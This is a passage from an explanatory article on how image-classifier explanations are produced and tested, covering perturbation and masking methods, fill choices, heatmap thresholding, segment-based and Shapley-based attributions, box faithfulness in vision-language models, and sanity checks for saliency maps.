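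In one of the paper's examples, ResNet50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" was brightest over the only black sheep, and the researchers suggest that the training pictures contained few black sheep. They also show failures in which the object stands out but the background is full of specks, partly because a few thousand masks are only a sample of the possible ones. Using more masks would reduce the specks, but the map would take longer to compute.

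*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes a pixel's RISE value as the classifier's average score when that pixel is visible. If covering parts of the image rarely lowers the score, this average is high for every pixel, so only differences within the map are informative. Suppose each eye is visible in half of the masks, independently of the other. If the classifier scores 0.9 when at least one eye is visible and 0 otherwise, the average is 0.9 for the left eye and 0.675 for a background pixel that doesn't affect the score. If the classifier needs both eyes to score 0.9, the averages are 0.45 and 0.225. The eyes exceed the background by 0.225 in both cases, so the two maps are identical once the software rescales them to the same range. Random covering therefore finds the eyes but doesn't show whether the classifier needs one or both.

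### Searching for the best mask

Instead of averaging over many masks, one can search for a single mask that has the desired effect. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for the smallest deletion that destroys the class score. Their mask $m$ has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel $u$, where 1 leaves the pixel alone and 0 replaces it completely. If $\Phi(x; m)$ is the picture after masking and $f_c$ the score of class $c$, the best mask is

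$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \lambda \sum_u \big(1 - m(u)\big) + f_c\big(\Phi(x; m)\big).$$

The sum penalizes every deleted pixel, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The other term is the class score after the deletion. The software computes the gradient of the whole expression with respect to the mask, adjusts the mask slightly, and repeats this 300 times. The same procedure can search for the smallest region that preserves the score if the expression instead penalizes the pixels that stay and rewards a high $f_c$.

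The result is an edit to the picture, so anyone with the classifier can check it. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon and not the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi then blurred a box around each by hand. Blurring the jar lowered the score from 0.610 to 0.351, and blurring the spoon lowered it to 0.015. They suspect that ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars. In a photograph of a pickup truck, another method had highlighted the back bumper, but blurring that area raised the score from 0.717 to 0.850.

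Searching for the mask that lowers the score most can produce masks that exploit the network's weaknesses on strange inputs. Such masks are little help in understanding how the network recognizes an object. One mask for a cup of espresso lowered the score from 0.9964 to 0.0000 by adding fine swirls along the rim. Another, for a maypole, left the pole visible and put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky. Fong and Vedaldi therefore restricted the search. They optimized a 28 by 28 grid of values and enlarged it smoothly, penalized differences between neighbouring values, and shifted the picture randomly by small amounts so that the mask had to work in slightly different positions.

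Fong and Vedaldi started each search with a blurred disc in the centre of the picture, as described in their paper's *Supplementary Materials*. They chose the smallest radius that cut the score by at least 99%, and the search then reshaped the disc. Because the starting disc is always central, wherever the object is, on its own it mainly shows how large an area must be blurred to cut the score that much. For comparison with other methods, they also slid a soft-edged disc of blur, 35 pixels wide, over the picture, because they expected it to cause fewer artefacts than a hard-edged grey square.

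A third procedure comes closest to measuring a circle directly. Fong and Vedaldi placed 784 blurred discs of various sizes at random positions, took the 10% that reduced the score most, and chose the smallest disc among them. They used only its centre, to test whether it fell on the object, but the procedure also measures how much blurring exactly that disc lowers the score. If someone instead draws a circle around the bright part of a heatmap, the effect of blurring that area is unknown until somebody tests it.

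They also used their masks to test a hypothesis about eyes. For each of 76 kinds of animal, the masks deleted the area around the eyes more strongly than the area around the feet. Real classifiers therefore seem to use eyes, though an average over masks can't show whether one eye would have been enough.

### Smallest sufficient and smallest destroying regions

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, name the two regions that such a search looks for. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of the picture that alone allows a confident classification. The smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification, which makes it a necessary region.

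Together, these two regions tell the husky classifiers apart. If one eye is enough for the classifier, the smallest sufficient region is a single eye and the smallest destroying region is both eyes. The two are swapped if the classifier needs both eyes. Dabkowski and Gal show a real case with a photograph of several seals. The sufficient region contained parts of one seal's whiskered face and kept the classifier over 90% confident. The destroying region was much larger because the search had to remove the evidence for all the seals.

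They wanted one mask that would serve both purposes, and so minimized

$$\lambda_1 \mathrm{TV}(M) + \lambda_2 \mathrm{AV}(M) - \log f_c(\text{region kept}) + \lambda_3 f_c(\text{region removed})^{\lambda_4}.$$

$\mathrm{TV}$ measures how rough the mask is, and $\mathrm{AV}$ measures how large it is. The third term favors masks that keep the score high when only the region remains, and the last term penalizes masks that leave the score high when the region is removed. When one eye is enough for a high score, the mask has to cover both eyes, because removing only one leaves the score at 0.9.

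To save time, Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network on 250,000 pictures to produce these masks in one step, at more than a hundred pictures a second. Early in training, the network ignored the label it was meant to explain and masked the most prominent object. They corrected this by giving it a false label 30% of the time and rewarding an empty mask in those cases. But the mask is only a prediction of what a search would have found, so measuring its effect still requires running the classifier on the masked picture.

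Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, return to running a separate search for every picture. Their method, SEAMS, looks for a compact mask that keeps the classifier's output close to the original. The target can be a class probability or the network's internal summary of the whole picture, and changing the target changes the mask for the same photograph. In a test on one vision transformer, they kept each method's top-ranked 10% of pixels and estimated the rest from surrounding pixels. The average probability of the label was 74.2% with SEAMS and 56.4% with the best of the nine other methods. The search took about 49 seconds per picture in that test, although a 5-second version also beat the other methods.

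Trędowicz and colleagues also checked whether the masks were due to chance. Repeating the search on the same network from different random starts gave similar masks, with a correlation of 0.84 for class probabilities. The correlation was only 0.27 between a small vision transformer and a small convolutional network. Random variation in the search can't explain a gap that large, so the two networks apparently had different sufficient regions for the same photographs. A circle measured on one classifier is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both predict "husky".

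### Causal search with ReX

Kelly and Chockler found their tiny sufficient regions with a tool called ReX. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) bases ReX on a theory of what it means for one event to cause another. ReX needs only the predicted label from the classifier, not gradients or probabilities.

ReX divides the picture into four parts and runs the classifier with different combinations of them covered. A part that keeps the label by itself gets a "responsibility" of 1. If the smallest combination that keeps the label has five parts, each gets 1/5, as *You Only Explain Once* (2023) explains. Parts without influence get 0 and drop out. ReX then keeps dividing the parts with high responsibility until the pieces are small enough. It repeats the process from several starting divisions. Finally, it ranks the pixels by responsibility and uses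 the ranking to assemble a small set that restores the label.

Each eye has a responsibility of 1 for the classifier that needs only one eye, and ½ for the classifier that needs both. The sliding patch ranked the two cases in the opposite order, giving each eye 0 when either was enough and 0.9 when both were needed.

Finding the smallest set would take too long, so the result is only approximately minimal. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) also uses ReX to compute "complete" explanations, which are minimal sets that keep the label when alone and change it when missing. These are generally larger than sets that are only sufficient.

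Kelly and Chockler prove that the sufficient and the necessary region must overlap if the classifier is monotonic, meaning that uncovering more of the picture never loses the label. If the regions didn't overlap, covering the necessary one would leave the sufficient one in full view, so the label would stay and the covered region wouldn't be necessary after all. Real classifiers aren't always monotonic, as the photograph that switched from "ladybug" to "eft" and back showed. For those that aren't, the two circled regions can lie in entirely different places.

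### What to put in the gap

All of these methods have to replace the covered pixels with something, and a picture has no neutral value that means "nothing here". Each fill therefore tests something slightly different:

| Fill | What the test measures | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grey, black or another flat colour | The effect of a flat patch in place of the region | The colour and the edges of the patch are new evidence |
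| Blur | The effect of losing fine detail | Large shapes and colours remain |
| Noise | The effect of replacing the region with random texture | Sharp contrasts can trigger odd responses |
| Generated content | The effect of replacing the region with something plausible | The generator may restore the evidence |

Dabkowski and Gal point out that a green fill may suggest grass and so raise the score of animals that often appear on grass, such as giraffes. Petsiuk and colleagues note that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background may, because of its outline, look to a classifier like a printed balloon. Blur avoids hard edges but removes little from a picture of the sea or of mountains, where most of the evidence is in broad areas of colour. If the blurred area is small, a good classifier can often use the surroundings to make up for the missing detail.

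Generated content is the most natural-looking way to fill a covered region, but it also changes what the test measures the most. In the Johns Hopkins test with smiling portraits, the generator put the smile back. The test therefore measures whether the mouth adds anything that can't be inferred from the rest of the picture, and it doesn't show that the classifier ignored the original mouth.

A more general objection is that a classifier has rarely, if ever, been trained on photographs with grey squares in them, let alone photographs that are 95% grey. Its score on such a picture may reflect the grey fill rather than the loss of the dog. Chockler and colleagues reply that a partly covered picture is a valid input, since objects in the world often stand in front of one another, and covering some pixels leaves the others unchanged. This is a good defence of a test that covers one eye, but it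 is less convincing for a test that leaves only 4% of the picture visible, because the result hardly resembles anything a camera would produce.

Other responses are more practical. Dabkowski and Gal vary the fill at random while training their masking network, using blur half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise, so that the network can't adapt to one kind of fill. They also propose cropping the picture to the smallest rectangle that contains the marked region and enlarging the crop, which needs no fill but stretches the object. Trędowicz and colleagues fill the gap with a mixture of a blurred copy and a strongly distorted copy of the picture. They include the distorted copy to keep the search from relying on leftover colour and texture, but they still say the region is sufficient only together with this mixture.

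The best fill may also depend on the kind of picture. *3D ReX* (2025), which applies the method to brain scans, calls the choice of fill debatable and cites a finding that ReX with a black fill marked areas close to the tumours that people had outlined. Brain scans already have a dark background, so black is less foreign to them than to a photograph of snow. But the outlines only show where the tumours are, so agreement with them doesn't establish that black was the right fill for measuring what the network used. *OCCAM* (2026) instead removes one nameable concept at a time. Removing the whole sled avoids a patch that cuts across it, but the space it occupied must still be filled with something.

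### Confident predictions from meaningless pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) searched for sufficient regions of any shape, including scattered single pixels. They first tested CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories. Their procedure repeatedly replaced one pixel with the average pixel value, each time choosing the pixel whose replacement reduced the network's confidence least. On average, less than 5% of the picture, or about 50 pixels, was enough for a confidence of 99%. To a person, these pixels look like random dots.

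Carter and colleagues kept a selected 5% of the pixels in every CIFAR-10 test picture. ResNet20, a convolutional network, labelled 92.5% of these reduced pictures correctly, the same share as for full pictures. With a random 5% of the pixels, its accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing. The networks were slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on the full pictures. Four people who classified 100 of the reduced pictures were right 19% of the time on average, compared with roughly 94% for people looking at full pictures. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a label in regions that contain nothing meaningful to people.

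The pattern also appeared on ImageNet, where the Inception v3 network needed about 9% of a picture on average to be 90% confident. For a pizza, the sufficient pixels were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. Many lay along the borders of the pictures, which Carter and colleagues take as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. The test doesn't support so strong a conclusion, since finding sufficient pixels at the border doesn't show that the network ignored the pizza. The search method also contributed to the number of pixels near the borders. On CIFAR-10, the faster procedure used for ImageNet chose more pixels near the edges than the original procedure did.

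To check whether the earlier results arose only because pictures that were 95% blank were unlike the networks' training data, Carter and colleagues trained new networks only on the remnants and tested them on remnants of other pictures. ResNet20 again reached 92.5% accuracy. On ImageNet, Inception v3 reached 71% on remnants with 10% of the pixels, compared with about 77% for the standard version on full pictures. Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels carry real statistical information about the label.

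The result rules out pure confusion, but the network that chose which pixels to keep had seen the full picture, so the pattern of kept pixels could itself reveal that network's answer. A new network might learn to use this pattern. Existing networks didn't benefit from it. One ResNet18 labelled 94.8% of its own remnants correctly, while a second ResNet18 trained on the same data labelled only 25.8% of them correctly. The remnants are enough for the network that chose them, but it is less clear how much they reveal about the photographs.

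Averaging the outputs of several networks made the sufficient sets larger, as did blanking out a random fifth of the pixels during both training and testing. For ResNet20, the blanking lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 92.5% to 91.0% but raised it on distorted ones from 69% to 75%. It also makes covered pictures more like the ones the network was trained on, but the explanation then applies to the retrained network instead of the original.

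Carter and colleagues conclude that if a classifier relies on scattered pixels, a faithful explanation should look like nonsense, and a method that favours sensible-looking regions will mislead. *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues* (2026), which applies ReX to sound, avoids the word "explanation" for such scattered sets because the word implies that a person can interpret them. LIME's segments, RISE's coarse grid and Fong and Vedaldi's smooth masks all exclude scattered pixels from the start. This restriction keeps the search from exploiting artefacts, but it also means these methods would draw a tidy region around the husky's face even if fifty stray pixels were enough for the prediction.

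## Turning a heatmap into a circle

Most of the methods described so far assign a number to every pixel, patch or segment. Reducing those numbers to a single circle requires a choice at every step.

Suppose a method has produced the following heatmap for the husky photograph, with the dog's head at the upper left and the sled at the lower right:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.1&0&0&0\\0.1&0.9&0.8&0.1&0\\0.1&0.7&0.6&0.1&0\\0&0.1&0.1&0.1&0.5\\0&0&0&0.5&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

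The values add up to 5.5. The block of four cells on the head holds 3.0 of this (55%), and the group of three cells on the sled holds 1.6 (29%). The other 0.9 is spread over nine cells.

### From numbers to a shape

The first step is to normalize the map, usually for each picture separately, because the highest value can differ greatly between pictures. Software either divides every value $s$ by the maximum or also subtracts the minimum first:

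$$\bar{s} = \frac{s}{\max s}, \qquad \hat{s} = \frac{s - \min s}{\max s - \min s}.$$

The minimum here is 0, so both formulas give the same values. The head's cells become 1.00, 0.89, 0.78 and 0.67, and the sled's become 0.67, 0.56 and 0.56. All other cells are 0.11 or 0.

The software then keeps only the cells that reach a threshold and groups neighbouring cells into connected patches. Finally, it selects one or more patches and fits a box or circle around them. In the example, the threshold has a large effect on the result:

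| Threshold | Cells kept | Patches | Tightest box around the largest patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 1 | 25 cells, the whole picture |
| 0.2 | 7 | 2 | 4 cells |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 4 cells |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 2 cells |

With a threshold of 0.2, the tightest box around the largest patch covers exactly the four cells on the head. The smallest circle containing those cells has a radius of $\sqrt{2}$ cells and an area of $2\pi$, or about 6.3 cells, so more than a third of the circled area lies outside them.

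Keeping both patches in one mark is worse. The seven cells make up 28% of the picture, but the smallest box around them covers 64% of it, and the smallest circle covers about 82%. Two separate circles would avoid this.

### What the drawing discards

If the software keeps only the largest patch, it drops the sled and 29% of the total importance from the explanation. The viewer sees a circled dog's head and cannot tell that another patch was left out.

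The drawing also doesn't show how close the choice was. "Largest" usually refers to area, not importance. If two of the empty cells next to the sled each had a value of 0.2, the sled's patch would have five cells and the head's only four. The circle would then move to the sled, even though the head's cells would still total 3.0 and the sled's only 2.0.

Normalization, like the rescaling of occlusion maps, hides the size of the effect, so a map a hundred times weaker than the example would give the same circle. It can also make a nearly flat map look sharply focused. If all values lie between 0.50 and 0.52, subtracting the minimum and then dividing by the new maximum stretches them to run from 0 to 1, and a high threshold then picks out a small spot. Dividing by the maximum without subtracting first leaves every value above 0.96, so the mark covers the whole picture.

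A circle also doesn't show whether a region counts for or against the prediction. Some methods, such as Grad-CAM, remove negative values, but if these remain, subtracting the minimum can make them look like support. When a map that runs from −0.9 to 0.9 is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a cell with no influence becomes 0.5 and a cell at −0.5 becomes 0.22. With a threshold of 0.2, both could end up inside the circle, although the second counts against "husky".

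A caption could restore much of the information lost in reducing a heatmap to a circle by giving the class score, the share of importance inside the circle and the next-largest region. But a share of 55% doesn't mean that covering the circled region would lower the score by 55%.

### How thresholds created apparent progress

Research on weakly supervised localization shows how much the threshold matters in practice. This research tries to find objects using networks trained only on image labels, usually by drawing a box from a classifier's heatmap. A common rule accepts a box if its overlap with a human-drawn box is at least half of the total area the two cover. By this rule, the circle around the head would count as correct, because its overlap with the four-cell block is 4/6.3, or 64%.

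Between 2016 and 2019, the best reported share of ImageNet pictures with both the right label and an acceptable box rose from 43.6% to 48.7%. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, tested whether the heatmaps themselves had improved. They gave each method the same pictures for tuning, used its best threshold and scored only the boxes. Class activation mapping, the oldest method, got 63.5% on ImageNet, averaged over three networks. None of the five newer methods beat it by more than 0.3 percentage points.

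Some newer methods spread the heatmap over a duck's body, for example, instead of just its face. At a fixed threshold such as 0.2, this makes the box larger and raises the score, but Choe and colleagues found that the advantage mostly disappeared when each method used its own best threshold. They also tested a blurred spot in the centre of every picture, regardless of its content. It scored 52.5%, so much of the apparent success at localization comes from photographers putting objects in the middle.

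The extended version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), lists how earlier studies drew their boxes. Some used a threshold of 0.2 and others 0.15, one searched for a good value, and one didn't discuss the threshold. The paper on the CutMix method described dividing the heatmap by its maximum, but the code also subtracted the minimum. The extended version considers boxes around all patches, not just the largest, and averages results over three overlap requirements (30%, 50% and 70%) because a single cutoff hides loose boxes. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) cites a result on bird photographs in which 98.45% of boxes passed the 50% rule, but the overlap score was only 73.12%.

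Finding the best threshold requires pictures in which people have already marked the objects. Choosing an explanation's threshold this way would fit the circle to the duck rather than to the evidence the classifier used. Choe and colleagues also prove that sometimes no threshold can separate the object from its background. If water is a stronger sign of "duck" than a duck's feet are, any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. They treat this as a flaw in the localization task, but in an explanation the water may belong inside the circle.

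### Ranking whole segments with XRAI

*XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) ranks segments that follow the picture's edges, which avoids fitting a shape to scattered pixels. It divides the picture into segments six times, from fine to coarse, so that the result doesn't depend on a single division. It discards segments smaller than 20 pixels and widens the others by 5 pixels to include their edges. It combines integrated gradients from a black and a white baseline, because each baseline alone misses pixels of its own color.

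XRAI starts with an empty region $M$ and repeatedly adds the segment $s$ with the most importance per newly covered pixel:

$$g_s = \frac{\sum_{i \in s \setminus M} A_i}{\text{area}(s \setminus M)},$$

where $A_i$ is the importance of pixel $i$ and $s \setminus M$ is the part of the segment not yet in the region. If the head, the sled and everything else were three segments in the 5-by-5 example, their densities would be 0.75, 0.53 and 0.05. A region limited to 16% of the picture would contain only the head, and one limited to 28% would also contain the sled. The user still has to choose a cutoff, but it is now an area, and the ranking preserves the runner-up. In a photograph of two goldfinches, the top 3% of the area showed one bird and the top 10% showed both.

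Adding up the values of several pixels also gives a more reliable result than reading each pixel alone. Kapishnikov and colleagues constructed score functions in which changing either of two pixels would sharply lower the score. Integrated gradients sometimes gave one of these pixels zero importance because of how the function behaved far from the actual picture, but the sum of the two was always correct. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, both animals had a mixture of positive and negative pixels for the label "cat", but the sum was positive over the cat and negative over the dog.

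On pictures with human-drawn outlines, XRAI scored 0.836 for matching the object, compared with 0.742 for Grad-CAM, which tended to highlight the gap between two objects. The difference was much smaller in a test that started with a blurred picture, sharpened the areas ranked highest and measured how much of the class score returned. With the Inception network, XRAI scored 0.720 and Grad-CAM 0.703, but with ResNet50, Grad-CAM scored slightly higher, at 0.760 compared with 0.749. XRAI's clean outlines come from the segmentation, which uses no information from the classifier, so a neat outline around a dog isn't evidence that the classifier used the whole dog.

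### MorphoSHAP and the choice of unit

A method can assign importance only to the units it starts with, such as pixels, square patches or segments. In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) argue that the choice of units changes the explanation and deserves as much attention as the formula for importance. Their method uses shapes as its units.

MorphoSHAP finds shapes by taking connected areas that are darker or brighter than a given grey level, filling any holes in them, and repeating this for other levels. Any two shapes are either separate or nested, as a pupil lies inside an eye. MorphoSHAP gives each shape one of eight size classes, from under 1% of the picture to at least half, and one of six names: elongated, circle, triangle, rectangle, polygon or complex.

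MorphoSHAP then covers various combinations of shapes with mid-grey and estimates each shape's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each player contributes to a joint result. For shape $i$ out of $M$ shapes, it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big],$$

where $S$ runs over all combinations of the other shapes and $f(S)$ is the class score when only the shapes in $S$ are visible. In other words, it is a weighted average of how much the score changes when the shape appears.

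The earlier husky example shows why the unit matters. If the two eyes are separate shapes, each gets a value of 0.45, whether either one is enough for a score of 0.9 or both are necessary. If the dog's dark facial markings join the eyes into a single shape, that shape gets 0.9. The explanation then has one important part instead of two, even though the classifier is the same.

Unlike a circle, the output keeps the sign and size of each contribution. It might list a large elongated shape with +0.41 and a rectangle with a negative value. The size categories and shape names mean the same thing in every picture, so Prabhakaran and colleagues can combine results for a whole class of images. For spiral galaxies, the classifiers depended on rectangular cores and complex arms.

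On ImageNet, MorphoSHAP averaged 0.876 over three networks, against 0.847 for the best competitor, in a test that restores pixels in order of importance and tracks the predicted label's probability. Prabhakaran and colleagues caution that the method may work less well when a prediction depends on fine texture. Its shape names also describe only outlines, so if a classifier responds to the fur inside a round patch, the entry will still be "circle". Any background that belongs to no shape stays visible throughout, so the method can never assign it importance.

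### Boxes that a model predicts

GC-Net, another method in the extended comparison by Choe and colleagues, trains a detector to output a rectangle or an ellipse without first making a heatmap. The training penalizes large shapes and shapes that leave the classifier confident when their contents are removed. Like Dabkowski and Gal's masking network, the detector predicts a region instead of measuring one. On ImageNet, GC-Net's boxes scored 9.9 points lower than those from class activation maps.

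An ordinary object detector is even less connected to the classifier, and would draw the same box around the dog if the classifier relied on the sled instead.

Vision-language models can draw boxes to justify their own answers. They write their replies piece by piece, so a box that comes after the answer "husky" can't have influenced that answer. A box that comes before the answer might have influenced it, but the order alone doesn't prove that it did.

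Some research on such models creates or checks boxes by how well they support an answer. In the pipeline of *Faithful-MR1* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash receives a question and its correct answer, then draws boxes around whatever is needed to verify the answer. *From Illusion to Intention* (2025) has a model judge whether a red rectangle on the picture contains all the evidence for an answer. *GRIT* (2025) trains models to write boxes into their reasoning and measures how well the boxes match the accompanying text. A box can do well on all these criteria even if the model that answered the question never used the boxed area.

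Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested more directly whether models use the image regions they select. The two models they studied, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, choose a box, receive an enlarged crop of it and continue reasoning. The questions concerned small objects in large photographs. Replacing the crop with one from the wrong place lowered accuracy by only 1.05 points for DeepEyes and 1.64 for Pixel-Reasoner, and neither drop was statistically significant. Inserting mistakes into the written reasoning lowered accuracy by 13.09 and 8.20 points, respectively.

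The models still had the full photograph, so they could have found the object without the crop. Liu and colleagues also compared overall accuracy, where newly wrong answers can cancel out newly right ones. The result shows that the models' answers rarely depended on the crops that supposedly supported them, but it doesn't show that the models ignored the picture. GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated the crops as supporting the model's answer in only 50% of cases for DeepEyes and 26% for Pixel-Reasoner.

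Liu and colleagues blame training that rewards models for zooming in, whatever the crop contains. They trained a model with an extra reward for small crops from which another model could answer the question correctly. The share of its crops that were sufficient for GPT-4o was 76%, up from 41% for Pixel-Reasoner, on which they based their method. A wrong crop now lowered the score by 3.66 points, a statistically significant drop, but mistakes in the text lowered it by 17.80.

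A different test changes the picture and checks whether the answer follows the model's own boxes. *See, Think, Use* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary pig and one with an altered number of legs, and asked a model to box every leg and, separately, to count the legs. When the boxes differed between the two pictures, the answer should have differed too. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, the answer differed in 92.2% of pairs in which an object was removed, but in only 10.9% of pairs in which the edited picture contradicted common knowledge. A version with four times as many parameters reached only 19.6% on the second kind of pair. The model could box an altered set of legs and still give the usual number.

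Replacing the picture with plain grey changed 94.6% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers to the questions about unusual pictures. The model depended on the image, but largely as a cue to recall the familiar number, and this test alone would not have revealed that failure.

When Ding and colleagues put the model's boxes into the prompt before the question, its answers followed the boxes in 60.9% of the unusual pairs. An answer that follows the box also repeats the box's mistakes. In some pictures, the model drew a "ghost box" where an object had been removed. When asked directly whether the object was there, the model was right in 46.7% of these cases, but with its own box in the prompt it was wrong in all of them.

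Masking the boxed area can also give a misleading result. In *Learning to Seek Evidence* (2025), an AI agent uses a tool that locates evidence in an image. Masking the tool's chosen region had no effect on the tool's score because the tool moved to the next-highest peak. But when the researchers masked the evidence that the agent had actually adopted, the agent's Brier score, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, rose by 0.029 in 77 cases. So the evidence did affect the agent's decisions, though the test covers one agent and few cases.

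### A red circle on the input changes the prediction

A circle drawn for human viewers can also influence a model that sees the marked picture. In *What does CLIP know about a red circle?*, Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2023) studied CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. They drew a red circle at each candidate location and used CLIP to score the marked pictures against captions such as "an image of the right ear of a dog". On bird photographs, this matched 58.2% of body-part names to the right place, compared with 25.5% for cropping the picture around each location and 8.2% for guessing.

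Circles worked better on average than arrows, squares or crosses, and red worked better than other colours. Shtedritski and colleagues suspect CLIP learned this from pictures people had annotated. They searched 6 million of its training images and found 70 with such marks, about 0.001%. Larger versions of CLIP responded to the circle much more reliably than smaller ones.

Adding a red circle can also make CLIP more likely to label a person a criminal. Shtedritski and colleagues had CLIP sort 1,000 computer-generated faces into positive, neutral and criminal categories. Adding a red circle raised the share that one large version labelled criminal from 63.9% to 80.9%. The share also rose for the three other vision transformers they tested, and for all four on photographs of real people. For a convolutional version, it rose slightly on the photographs but fell on the generated faces. The researchers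 suggest that the training data included police footage and missing-person reports in which people were circled.

A marked photograph is therefore a different input from the original. If someone circles the husky's head and asks a vision-language model whether the head explains its answer, the circle itself may direct the model's attention to the head. The same concern applies to the judge in *From Illusion to Intention*, which receives an image with a red rectangle and an instruction to pay attention to the area inside it. To test a region's role in the original prediction, researchers need to give the model the picture without the mark.

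Zhuang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *FALIP* that the red circle shifts CLIP's attention towards the marked area. But on four collections of labelled pictures, including dog breeds and bird species, the circle slightly lowered classification accuracy, which they attribute to the red line interfering with fine details. Their alternative leaves the picture unmarked and increases the class token's attention to patches in the chosen area. This raised accuracy on all four collections. It also beat the red circle at finding objects from descriptions in the simplest setup, although the circle was slightly ahead on some tests when both methods used additional processing. The altered model receives the original pixels but processes them differently, so its output can't show which region the unaltered model used.

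## Testing whether the region reflects the model

An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, would outline the husky's head without using a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared an edge detector's output with heatmaps from common explanation methods and found that some were strikingly similar. So a heatmap that looks convincing may just trace the edges in the photograph and have little to do with the network.

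Researchers usually have no known correct map to compare against, so they work out what should be true of a faithful map and check whether it is. Networks with deliberately planted faults are a partial exception.

### Replacing the learned weights

A faithful heatmap should change when the network does. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer that produces the class scores and working down until every layer was random. For Inception v3 this took 17 stages. At each stage they computed a new heatmap for the same picture and measured how similar it was to the original heatmap. If a method produces the same heatmap for a network that has learned nothing, the heatmap can't be showing what the trained network learned.

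In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network on them. The network memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels, but such a network does no better than guessing on new pictures. Its heatmaps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues had used to add fine detail. The two failing methods produced almost the same picture with random weights as with trained ones.

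The result for integrated gradients depends on whether the map shows the signs of the pixel values or only their magnitudes. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird was still recognizable after several stages of randomization, but the signs were scrambled. This happens because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. Suppose the baseline is black and two pixels have brightness 0.9 and 0.1. Average gradients of 0.5 and −0.6 give them values of 0.45 and −0.06. If new random weights change the gradients to −0.4 and 0.7, the values become −0.36 and 0.07. Both signs flip, but the brighter pixel still has a much larger magnitude, so a map that shows only magnitudes hardly changes. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also reports that randomizing the last layer reduces the rank correlation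 between the original and new maps to nearly zero.

Three years later, Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that a method can fail the test because of the pictures used. A picture of a handwritten digit has nothing to highlight except the digit, so a trained network's map should highlight it, and an untrained network's map may well do so too. The two maps can then look alike even if the method works perfectly. Photographs with one centred object have the same problem to a lesser degree.

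Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, each picture combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one. They don't report a similarity score for these maps, but the examples are enough to disprove the claim that guided backpropagation always ignores what a network has learned.

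Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the test also rewards bad maps. A common way to compare two maps $A$ and $B$ is the structural similarity index, which compares small patches and includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances within the patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance and $C$ is a small constant. If a method outputs fresh random noise every time, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity, which counts as an excellent result. Gradient maps, with their scattered dots, benefit from this.

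Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should often stay partly the same. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the class score depend on it, so the lake should stay blank when someone randomizes only the upper layers. In ResNet-34, where connections carry information past each block of layers, randomizing some single layers left even the class scores strongly correlated with the originals. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) makes the similar point that a partly randomized model may still make meaningful predictions, in which case an unchanged explanation isn't necessarily wrong. This is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change. It doesn't explain why guided backpropagation produced nearly the same picture after every layer was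 randomized, though Yona and Greenfeld's objection might.

The test is still in wide use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it along with several later variants, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) describes a version that adds noise to the layers as a common sanity check. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which deals with aerial and satellite images, uses a variant that doesn't compare the two maps directly. It measures how complex each map is, written $\xi$, and calculates the relative increase:

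$$\frac{\xi(\text{map from the random network}) - \xi(\text{map from the trained network})}{\xi(\text{map from the trained network})}.$$

If complexity rises from 2 to 3, the score is 0.5. A method that always outputs noise would score about zero, so this variant removes the reward for noise. But it no longer measures whether the two maps highlight different places.

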